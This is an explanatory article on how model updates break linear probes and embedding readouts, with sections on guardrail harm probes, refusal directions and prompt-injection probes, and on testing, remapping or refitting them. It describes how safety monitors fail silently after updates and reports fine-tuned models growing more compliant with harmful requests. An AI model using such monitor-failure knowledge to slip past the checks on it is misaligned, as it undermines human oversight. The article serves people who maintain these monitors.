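# Keeping downstream readouts valid while an underlying representation keeps changing

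## What a readout is and how a model update can break it

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. The list that a layer computes for an input is the model's *representation* of that input. Researchers also call these numbers activations, or an embedding when the list is the model's output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's list holds 4,096 numbers.

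A *readout* is any function that people fit to a representation so that it returns a judgement, a score or a match. The plainest kind is the *linear probe*. With h for the representation, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of every number times its weight, and b is a constant. A score at or above a chosen *threshold* counts as a yes. To fit a probe, an engineer runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled inputs through the model, records h for each, and has a standard routine find the w and b that best separate the yes cases from the no cases. The model itself stays as it was.

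Updating the model after the probe is trained can break the probe. An *update* can be more training, fine-tuning on a narrower task, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or replacement with another model. After most updates, the same input produces a different h, and that difference is called *drift*. The weights in w were fitted to the old model's h, so the probe's scores may no longer mean what they did before, even though it still produces them without an error message.

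### Three everyday cases

A company that serves a language model can screen incoming requests with a harm probe. It sets the probe's threshold once, so that the probe flags perhaps 1% of harmless requests. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) study the case where this setup is most vulnerable, when the model's developer ships a new release on its own schedule and the company keeps the old probe and threshold.

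Photo search is a readout too. The software runs every picture through an embedding model once and stores the resulting embeddings. It then runs each search query through the same model and returns the pictures whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. If the model changes, new queries and old pictures no longer share a space, so the operator has to recompute every stored embedding, which is known as *backfilling*. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) considered this problem for collections of millions and sometimes billions of images. It also affects home users. *Searching*, a help page for the self-hosted photo library Immich, tells anyone who switches the search model to re-process every photo, and warns that leftovers from the old model occasionally cause errors. Google's *Embeddings* page says that the spaces of gemini-embedding-001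 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible and that upgrading requires re-embedding all existing data. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a program could compute distances between old and new embeddings without raising an error, but those distances would be meaningless.

A value head belongs to a different kind of system, an agent that learns a *world model*, which represents the current situation and predicts what will happen next. The value head uses that representation to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from then on, and the agent prefers actions that lead to high estimates. The value head and the world model ordinarily train together, so they stay roughly matched. If people checked a value head and then froze it, it would not adjust as the representation changed. Its estimates could become wrong, and the agent would still use them to choose actions.

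### What can change underneath a readout

Drift covers quite different events, and the remedy depends on which one has happened.

In the mildest case, the new model carries the same information in new coordinates. The update has rotated, shifted or stretched the representations, but a newly fitted probe would work as well as the old one did. Much of the drift after fine-tuning seems to be of this kind. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four targets, including harmful requests and private data, and then updated the models. Where the frozen probes had become worse at telling cases apart, retraining them on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

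An update can also add or remove information that a readout could use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found added information in all eight of its comparisons between a base model and a successor trained from it. In each, a probe fitted on the successor separated unsafe from safe prompts slightly better than the base model's probe did on the base model. The base model's probe, applied unchanged to the successor, achieved only part of that gain, or none.

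The clearest case of loss is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary harmless data to produce 138 versions, 84 of which became noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. They then applied the original models' probes, unchanged, to the new versions at the last token (word or word fragment) of the request and at the last token before the answer. At the second position, in the versions whose refusals had weakened, the unchanged probe kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while a refitted probe kept 0.67. The difference is roughly the separation that was still there but laid out differently. The remaining 0.33 is separation that no refitted linear probe recovered at that position, although a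 probe at the end of the request still found it.

The third possibility is a change in the concept. One concept may split into several, several may merge, or the new model may represent the world in other terms and have nothing that corresponds to the old concept. The results of Cao and colleagues come close to a split. On the original models and the original test requests, the probes at both places sorted harmful from harmless almost perfectly, so they seemed to detect the same thing. But on harmless requests written to look harmful, the later probe flagged 47% to 83% and the earlier one only 1% to 6%. The later probe evidently responds to something close to the model's inclination to refuse, and the earlier one to something closer to the content of the request. Fine-tuning lowered the first signal and left the second unchanged. The original models already contained both signals under the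 single label "harmful", but the update separated them enough for the difference to matter.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, a representation has only two numbers. Harmful requests scatter around the point (+1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The best linear probe uses only the first number, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. With the threshold at 0, a harmless request causes a false alarm when noise raises its first number by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The probe catches 97.7% of harmful requests.

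Those two percentages depend on where the threshold sits. *AUC*, the usual summary of a probe's quality, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For bell-shaped scores it has a simple formula, which Tsatsos derives as follows. Let d′ be the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations. Draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference is itself bell-shaped, with a mean of d′ standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations, so it comes out positive with probability

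AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example d′ is 2/0.5 = 4, and AUC is 0.998.

Now let an update rotate the two class means about the origin by an angle θ while the probe stays put. The probe responds only to the first coordinate, where the means now sit at +cos θ and −cos θ, so d′ shrinks to 4 cos θ. Other updates do other things:

| Change under the frozen probe | AUC | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | AUC after refitting |
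|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Means rotate by 30° | 0.993 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0.998 |
| Means rotate by 75° | 0.77 | 30% | 70% | 0.998 |
| Everything shifts by +1 along the first axis | 0.998 | 50% | over 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Noise doubles | 0.92 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |

A rotation of 30° barely lowers the probe's AUC. The cosine of 30° is 0.87, so the probe loses 13% of the separation, but AUC changes little with separation when it is near 1. By 75° the probe performs poorly, though refitting would restore it completely. The shift raises every score by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but half of all harmless requests now trigger the alarm. Doubled noise is the only change in the table that refitting cannot fix, because it destroys information.

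Real updates show the same pattern. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in four base models and found that distillation and instruction tuning rotated it by 17° to 35°. The AUC of the unchanged probes shifted by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of their separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine rule. This is probably because a space of several thousand dimensions has many directions at right angles to w, and movement along any of them doesn't change the score.

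When Shire and Kim replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned release, false alarms at the old threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUC change in their main set of 16 public updates. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the harm was in the extra false alarms. A later update of the same model family instead cut detection from 74% to 37%, again with AUC nearly unchanged. The shift in the average score of harmless prompts and the change in the spread of those scores account for most of the change in the false-alarm rate. Together they reproduced it to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons, against 73% for the shift alone. Both are calculated from scores measured after the update, so they explain the failure but do not predict it.

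### What "still valid" can mean

Asking whether a readout survived an update can mean any of four questions, and a yes to one is weak evidence of a yes to the others.

The readout may still rank cases correctly, which is what AUC measures. Ranking is most of what matters in a photo search, since the user only looks at the top of the list.

An alarm also needs its old threshold to remain valid after the update. The Mistral probe passed the ranking test easily but failed this one. Checking the threshold takes little work, since it only requires running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many set off the alarm. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold using such prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without any new labels.

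It is harder to establish whether the readout still tracks the same concept, because the test set must include cases where the concept appears without its look-alikes, or the look-alikes without the concept. Tsatsos trained on a prompt set built for this, with pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". But on prompts from another source, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that only sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. The probes were therefore responding partly to dangerous-sounding wording even before any update. A concept can also describe the model rather than the input. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes for sycophancy, where the label records whether the model changes its answer to suit the user. Different models do this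 on different prompts, so an old label can be false for the new model. These probes transferred worse than probes for properties of the text.

Finally, the model may or may not still use what the readout detects. At the end of the request, the frozen probes of Cao and colleagues detected harmful requests with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A probe can establish that information is present, but to learn whether that information drives behaviour, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by editing the representation and watching what the model does. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either place.

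### Reuse, map, constrain or refit

In practice the owner of a readout has four courses open when the model changes.

Reusing the old readout after testing it is the option that takes the least work, but how risky it is depends on the update. Duan found that quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, never made a probe unusable in 840 test cases, whereas fine-tuning lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

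A second option is to map the new representation back to the old one, or map the old readout to the new representation. The owner runs unlabelled *reference inputs* through both models and fits a function that converts one model's representations into the other's. Alpman and Altun used 600 ordinary sentences to do this between models from different developers. On their main tasks about properties of the text, the mapped probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of a *native readout*, which is fitted from scratch on the new model.

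Whoever trains the new model can instead constrain it so that the old readout still works. Shen and colleagues call an embedding model backward-compatible when its embeddings can be compared directly with the old model's stored ones. In the strict form, the new embedding of one image and the old embedding of another must be at least as close as the two old embeddings were if the images show the same person or thing, and at least as far apart if they don't. Customers who receive a finished model from a vendor cannot constrain its training this way.

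The remaining option is refitting, which means training a new w and b on the new model's activations, with either fresh or stored labels. For a search index, this is a full backfill, in which every item is re-embedded with the new model. Alpman and Altun, who study mapping, advise refitting whenever the original labelled texts are still available, because it takes few resources and usually works better. They reserve mapping for cases where the texts have been deleted, are private or belong to someone else. Refitting assumes that each old label still corresponds to one thing in the new model. If "harmful" now covers two things that the model treats differently, someone has to decide which one the readout was meant to detect.

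## Testing an old readout on the new model

Keeping the old readout takes less work than mapping, constraining or refitting, provided that someone tests it first. The test needs activations from the new model, labelled inputs, and a thousand or more ordinary inputs that should not set off an alarm. It has five steps:

1. Run the old readout unchanged on the new model and compare its AUC with what it scored on the old one. "Unchanged" covers the preprocessing too. Most probes first subtract each number's average and divide by its standard deviation, and those figures come from the old model. Recomputing them is already a small repair.
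2. Fit a native readout on the new model, at the same layer and on the same training inputs. An old probe that still scores 0.90 is missing something if a native one scores 0.95.
3. Fit a classifier to the text alone, for instance to counts of words or short character sequences. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be little more than a keyword detector. Such a probe can survive an update simply because the words of a prompt stay the same when the model changes.
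4. Count how many harmless inputs now score above the old threshold. Then reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is back where it was, and see how many harmful inputs the readout catches at that rate.
5. Repeat all this on inputs from another source, written by other people for another purpose.

### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos carried out most of these steps on four base models. Each had two successors, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model, and the chat model released by the base's own developer. The prompts came from XSTest, the set that pairs killing a Python process with killing a person. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The probe's input was the average activation over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type of wording and always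 tested the probe on a group it had not been trained on.

| Base model | Old probe on base | Distilled: old probe / native | Rotation | Chat: old probe / native | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
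| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe did almost as well on the new model as it had on the old one, and sometimes better. It scored below a native probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. These gaps are small, but they are less certain than three decimal places imply because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training prompts. The data do not rule out a loss of a few hundredths for some of the models.

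The size of the rotation did not predict the result. Under distillation, the four largest rotations came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest with changes of +0.006 and +0.027. The safety direction also did not rotate unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

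### Why the rotation costs so little

Llama-3.1-8B shows how a 35° rotation can do so little damage. The cosine of 35.1° is 0.82, so the cosine rule predicts that the old probe keeps 82% of the separation available in the distilled model. The native probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.930) = 2.09

and 82% of that is 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.886. So even if the rule held exactly, the old probe would fall only 0.022 below the 0.908 it scored on the base model. Two things soften the blow: AUC changes slowly near the top of its scale, and distillation made the two classes slightly easier to separate in the first place.

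The measured AUC of 0.897 was better still. The cosine rule assumes that prompts scatter equally in every direction, which may not be true. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that an update leaves the first number alone and moves the class means apart along the second, to (+1, +0.7) and (−1, −0.7). The direction between the means turns by 35°, but the old probe doesn't use the second number, so its scores are unchanged and its d′ is still 4. Its loss relative to a native probe depends on how much using the second number improves the native probe's d′. With noise of 0.5 in both directions, a native probe reaches 4.88, and the old one keeps 82% of that, as the rule predicts. If prompts of both classes already scatter widely along the second direction, with a standard deviation of 2, the native probe reaches only 4.06 and the old one keeps 98.5%.

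Something like this may explain why the old probes kept more separation under distillation than the cosine rule predicts. But that pattern comes from four models, and among the chat models two kept more separation than predicted and two kept less, so measuring transfer directly is safer than inferring it from an angle.

### What the probe responds to

On XSTest, the base models' probes beat the best text-only classifier in every round of testing. That classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUC of 0.728.

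Results were weaker on the second source, OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too readily. Tsatsos took from it 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage was 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The probes therefore separate sensitive topics from everyday ones very well, but separate harmful prompts from those that only sound harmful rather badly. When ordinary instructions serve as the harmless class, every probe scores at least 0.944, so a tester who uses only these easy negatives will approve a probe that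 blocks about a third of legitimate requests that sound harmful.

Updating the model did not cause these problems. On OR-Bench, too, moving to a successor model changed AUC by only −0.015 to +0.053. The old probe worked about as well on the new model as on the old one, but it was already partly detecting alarming language before the update.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a more severe version of the same problem. Laubrock tested probes on six open base models and their post-trained versions (fine-tuned to act as assistants), using them to distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. On short chat messages, a classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, while the typical probe reached 1.35. A probe fitted on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5, even within the same model. Features that indicate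 AI writing in a newspaper can indicate human writing in a chat. Testing on newspaper text alone would not have revealed this reversal, before or after a model update.

### Holding the false-alarm rate fixed

A ranking test also misses most threshold failures. Shire and Kim checked 156 combinations of update and layer for cases in which the false-alarm rate at the old threshold had at least doubled or at least halved. A rule based on AUC caught 2% of them. A check that needs only stored harmless prompts caught 92%, and it correctly passed 90% of the combinations that were fine. It estimates how much the false-alarm rate has changed as

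G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the old threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same figures afterwards. A value of 2 or more, or 0.5 or less, sets off a warning. If the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, G comes to 3.4. The owner could also just count the alarms, but with 1,000 stored prompts only about ten lie above a 1% threshold, so the count is noisy. The mean and standard deviation use all 1,000.

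Resetting the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate but does not guarantee that the probe still catches as much at that rate. Across all the updates that Duan tested, the median AUC of the harm probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, AUC fell by 0.014 and the share caught by nearly 12 points. Detection at a low false-alarm rate depends on the extreme end of the score distribution, which contributes little to AUC.

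### Where in the prompt the readout sits

Tsatsos found almost no loss, but Duan found that fine-tuning often broke frozen probes. Part of the explanation may be where each took the activations. Tsatsos averaged them over the end of the prompt's own text, while Duan used the final token of the prompt in chat format, where the answer begins.

Laubrock compared these two places by training probes on the base model and testing them on the post-trained one, and vice versa. Each model's activations were rescaled with that model's own averages, so this tests only whether the direction carries over; a frozen probe would also be exposed to shifts in those averages. Probes on activations averaged over the text to be judged transferred well, with an average loss of at most 0.15 d′ at every depth. Many of these probes were at ceiling, which would hide small losses, but the largest loss was only 0.16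 on the short chats, where the probes were not at ceiling. At the last position before the answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9 d′. For scale, a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

Refitting did not always make up for this. After post-training, native probes at the answer position also did worse on at least one kind of text in four of the six model families. In Gemma 3 4B, their d′ dropped by 0.52 on newspaper articles and by 0.90 on textbook summaries. OLMo 2 showed no such decline. So some updates leave less information to decode at that position, at least for a linear probe, while the same information remains available a few tokens earlier. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful requests.

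An intervention supports this account. Laubrock ran the base version of the model Apertus on textbook summaries and, halfway up the network, replaced some of its activations with those of the fine-tuned version. Replacing the activations for the text itself did not change the accuracy of the model's answers, which stayed at a d′ of 0.43. Replacing those for the question that followed the text lowered it to −0.42, below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. At lower layers the two effects were less clearly separated, and in Apertus the text's activations accounted for part of the change.

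Position cannot be the full explanation, because Duan fine-tuned small chat models on narrow data, whereas Tsatsos compared complete releases. The choice of prompts also matters. Duan's XSTest probe was by far the most stable of the four, with its AUC falling by 0.05 or more in 8% of cases, against 57% for the probe that detects private data. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear losses in standard XSTest probes after small fine-tunes on refusals, and no comparable drop after quantisation alone.

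### Truth and refusal

Models seem to learn some concepts before post-training and others during it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions for truth and refusal in base and post-trained models. The truth direction runs from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones. Probes built from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified statements in the chat version about as accurately as probes built from the chat version itself, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points over six sets of simple statements. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction.

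The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had very little in common with the chat model's. Removing the chat model's own direction from its activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. This tests steering, and a direction that fails to steer a model may still be good enough to classify its inputs. The result is also consistent with the modest rotations that Tsatsos measured, because those concern whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model is about to refuse it. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so there was not much refusal to find before post-training.

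A newer paper, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), narrows down when the change happens. It follows the published checkpoints of an OLMo model from the base through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to the finished chat version. The base model has essentially no working refusal direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the model has one, and it stays closely aligned with the final model's direction through all later stages. How refusal works may also depend on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions across post-training methods in three model families, and Tsatsos cites it as evidence that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

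Thresholds show a similar break. When Shire and Kim moved a harm probe from the base version of OLMo 2 to the version after supervised fine-tuning, false alarms rose almost sixfold. They rose by about 5% at each of the next two stages. The input also changed from raw text to chat format at the first step, so the training may not account for the whole increase.

The results of Du and colleagues don't settle the question even for truth, because none of their six test sets contained negated statements. Laubrock trained probes on statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied them, in the same model, to statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. They were apparently detecting whether the city and the country belong together. After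 supervised fine-tuning, probes trained in the same way tended to score the true statements higher, with a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05. The probes therefore picked up a different property after fine-tuning, even though the training statements and labels were the same.

The models' answers changed even more. The Apertus base model's answers to the negated statements were worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.88, and after fine-tuning they were practically perfect. Probes trained on the negated statements themselves were perfect throughout, so they alone would not have revealed any change.

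### When the update is meant to change the answer

A frozen truth probe is harder to test when the update alters what the model believes. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents to install particular beliefs and habits. They either trained the chat model directly or used a method they call grafting, in which they trained its base model and added the resulting weight change to the chat model. They fitted truth probes on the original chat model, using 1,600 true or false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, and applied these probes unchanged to the altered models.

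The probes still worked fairly well on ordinary facts. On the original Qwen3-14B their AUC was 1.000, but this was on their own training statements and so overstates their accuracy; they averaged 0.947 on kinds of fact left out of training. They scored between 0.968 and 0.985 on directly trained versions of the model and around 0.99 on grafted ones. The format of the prompt made more difference. When the statements were placed inside the chat setups in which people would use the model, the average was between 0.87 and 0.90 for directly trained versions, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the original. For one variant of the training, the AUC fell from 0.994 on bare statements to 0.797 behind one of the system prompts, a drop that testing only bare statements would have missed.

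Nutter and colleagues then tested the same probes on statements about whether something exists, using real, fictional and newly invented names. The AUC for telling real from unreal fell from 0.84 in the original model to 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 after grafting. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it hardly fell.

The drop in Qwen3-14B could mean that the probe had stopped working, or that it still worked and the model had become confused. The model's answers suggest that confusion was at least part of it, since the directly trained model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Scores on ordinary facts fell much less, which also supports this explanation. These scores are a useful control whenever an update is supposed to change only one belief, because a truth probe should still do well on everything else. But they did fall in chat format, and the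 model's answers changed mainly by making invented companies more believable, while the larger change in the probe scores was that real things became less so. Fitting a new truth probe on ordinary facts in the altered model, then applying it to the same names, would help to separate the two explanations.

### From early checkpoints to late ones

Pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from raw text, changes a model far more than most updates do. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether a readout still works after further pretraining. Their probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. When fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, it had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. On the last checkpoint of Apertus, a probe fitted at step 400,000 had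 an AUC of 0.743, compared with 0.786 for a probe fitted on the last checkpoint itself.

This is weak evidence about ordinary probes, because the readout is a small neural network that takes in activations from every layer. A linear probe had an average AUC of only 0.58 even on the checkpoint where it was fitted. Another design, which attached small trainable adjustments to the model's weights, fell from an AUC of 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the end of training.

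The good result also has a simpler possible explanation. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a readout that predicted difficulty from the wording would transfer just as well. Liu and colleagues compared their probe with the linear one and with a prediction from the model's loss, but neither comparison rules this out. One of their experiments makes it more plausible. They added random noise to the weights of an OLMo checkpoint, and its average benchmark score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe predicted a fall from 0.52 to 0.46, while its AUC slipped only from 0.79 to 0.76. It still separated harder questions from easier ones almost as well as before, but it missed most of the drop in the model's score. A text-only baseline, step 3 of the test, would show how much of the transfer comes from the questions.

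### When to keep the old readout

Reusing a readout unchanged is a reasonable default after quantisation. It is also reasonable between the later stages of one line of post-training, if the readout concerns a property of the input and takes its activations from the input's own text. The threshold still needs checking every time. For other changes, there are at least some usable limits for deciding when a readout no longer works. Duan treats a probe as stale if its AUC has dropped by 0.05 or has fallen below 0.70, and Shire and Kim treat a threshold as broken if the false-alarm rate has doubled or halved.

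Some signs should rule out reuse even when AUC looks healthy:

- a native probe catches clearly more at the same false-alarm rate
- the text classifier does as well as the probe
- the ranking reverses on a second source
- results on bare text and in the real chat format disagree
- the readout concerns something the model does, such as refusing, and the old model was a base model that rarely did it

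The evidence is mixed on whether an update endangers the readout for whatever it was meant to change. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning a model to remove private data did the most harm to the probe for private data, but safety fine-tuning left the probe on the XSTest prompts largely intact. Duan also found that features known before an update, such as its type and the quality of the original probe, predict much of the damage, so an owner with many probes can use them to decide which to test first.

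Anyone who can complete step 2 of the full test has just built a native readout, and might as well use it. Alpman and Altun recommend this when the labelled texts are still available. The case for reuse is stronger where an organisation runs many readouts over many releases and can run the full test on only a sample of them, or where the old readout has been through a long validation that nobody wants to repeat. If the labels are gone, the owner can still check the false-alarm rate with harmless prompts, but cannot measure how many harmful prompts the readout now misses.

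## Carrying a readout across with a fitted map

A probe fitted on Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights, but each layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers, so the probe can't run on Llama unchanged. Even when the sizes match, two separately trained models may not store the same information in the same place. Someone who no longer has the labels can still move the probe by fitting a map between the two models on unlabelled reference inputs.

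### How the transfer works

1. Run a few hundred or a few thousand reference inputs through both models and record the activations at a similar depth in each. For input number i, call the old model's activation aᵢ and the new model's bᵢ.
2. Centre both sets. Subtract the old model's average activation, μ_old, from every aᵢ, and the new model's average, μ_new, from every bᵢ. This removes any constant offset between the models.
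3. Fit a matrix R that brings each R·aᵢ as close as possible to its partner bᵢ.
4. Fold R into the probe. If R is a rotation, the new model's score for an activation h is

score = (R·w)·(h − μ_new) + w·μ_old + b

The last two terms are constants, and R·w is a new list of weights, so the owner computes them once. After that, the transferred probe takes one weighted sum per request, as a native probe does. The owner still needs to reset the threshold on harmless inputs.

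### The best rotation

The usual choice for R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Such a matrix leaves every length and angle as it was, which in symbols is RᵀR = I. Finding the best one is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem. The quantity to minimise is the total squared distance between the partners:

Σ‖R·aᵢ − bᵢ‖² = Σ‖aᵢ‖² + Σ‖bᵢ‖² − 2 Σ bᵢ·(R·aᵢ)

The first two sums do not depend on R, because a rotation preserves lengths. So the best R maximizes Σ bᵢ·(R·aᵢ). That sum equals trace(RᵀM), where M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entries measure how each number in the new model varies with each number in the old one.

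A singular value decomposition writes M as U·S·Vᵀ. U and V are rotations, and S has non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this gives

trace(RᵀM) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

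R = U·Vᵀ

The decomposition finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the reference inputs vary together. R turns each direction in the old model onto its partner in the new one.

The same method works for models of different sizes, but R drops any part of the probe that lies outside the span of the centred reference inputs. With 600 inputs, that span has at most 599 dimensions.

### Other ways to connect two models

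*Ridge regression* drops the requirement that the map be a rotation. It fits any matrix W that predicts the old activations aᵢ from the new activations bᵢ, minimising the average of ‖W·bᵢ − aᵢ‖² plus λ‖W‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large entries. A neural map replaces the matrix with a small network, which can fit nonlinear relationships. The network cannot be folded into the probe, so the system has to evaluate it on every request.

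*Relative representations* do without a map. They describe an input by how similar its activation is to the activation of each reference input in the same model:

r(h) = (cos(h, b₁), cos(h, b₂), …, cos(h, b_N))

Rotating a model's activations, or stretching them all equally, leaves these similarities unchanged, so an engineer can fit a probe on the old model's r and apply it to the new model's r. But the system has to store all the reference activations and compare each request with every one of them.

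### Thirty transfers between six models

Alpman and Altun ran the most thorough test of these methods on language models. They moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The reference inputs were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They took activations 60% of the way up each network, at the last token before the answer.

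Most of the probes were *mean-shift* probes, in which w is the average activation of the yes cases minus the average of the no cases. The AUC columns below cover the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. The share kept is the transferred probe's AUC minus 0.5, divided by the native probe's AUC minus 0.5. It is a median over pairs, so it can differ slightly from the ratio computed from the two columns before it.

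| Test set | What the probe separates | Native AUC | Transferred AUC | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
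| TruthfulQA | True and false answers | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

These figures compare each transferred probe with a native probe of the same kind. On TruthfulQA, the native logistic regression probe is better than the native mean-shift probe, and the transferred mean-shift probe has only 74% of the native logistic regression probe's advantage over chance.

As with frozen probes, AUC does not show all of the loss. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on the safe XSTest prompts, native mean-shift probes caught 86% of the unsafe prompts and transferred ones caught 81%. Transferred logistic probes caught only 51%. The threshold has to be set on harmless prompts of the same kind as the traffic. When Alpman and Altun set it on harmless prompts from another dataset, the false-alarm rate on XSTest rose to 31% for transferred probes and 27% for native ones.

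Logistic regression transfers worse because it often relies on directions in which activations hardly vary. These directions can separate two classes cleanly, but they correspond much less well between models than high-variance directions do. Tuning the probe to do its best on the old model makes the problem worse. For one probe of this general type on TruthfulQA, extra training data raised AUC on the probe's own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered AUC after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62.

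The choice of reference sentences also matters. Alpman and Altun tested probes for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions, on a dataset the probes had not seen. The transferred mean-shift probes had an AUC of 0.78 with 600 SQuAD sentences as references, and 0.89 with 600 inputs mixed from prose, code, dialogue and text in ten other languages. The mixed inputs also gave a higher AUC than 5,000 SQuAD sentences.

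Transferring a probe saves few labels. A native probe needs 57 labelled examples from the new model to match the transferred one on MATH-500, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 4 or fewer on XSTest. An owner who can label sixty prompts may not need the map. A native probe needs more labels to match an average of probes transferred from several old models, with 27 on TruthfulQA and over 64 on hh-rlhf and MATH-500.

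### Where the transferred probes failed

Transfer failed most clearly for sycophancy, where the correct label can differ between models. Logistic probes averaged an AUC of 0.82 on their own model and 0.62 after transfer.

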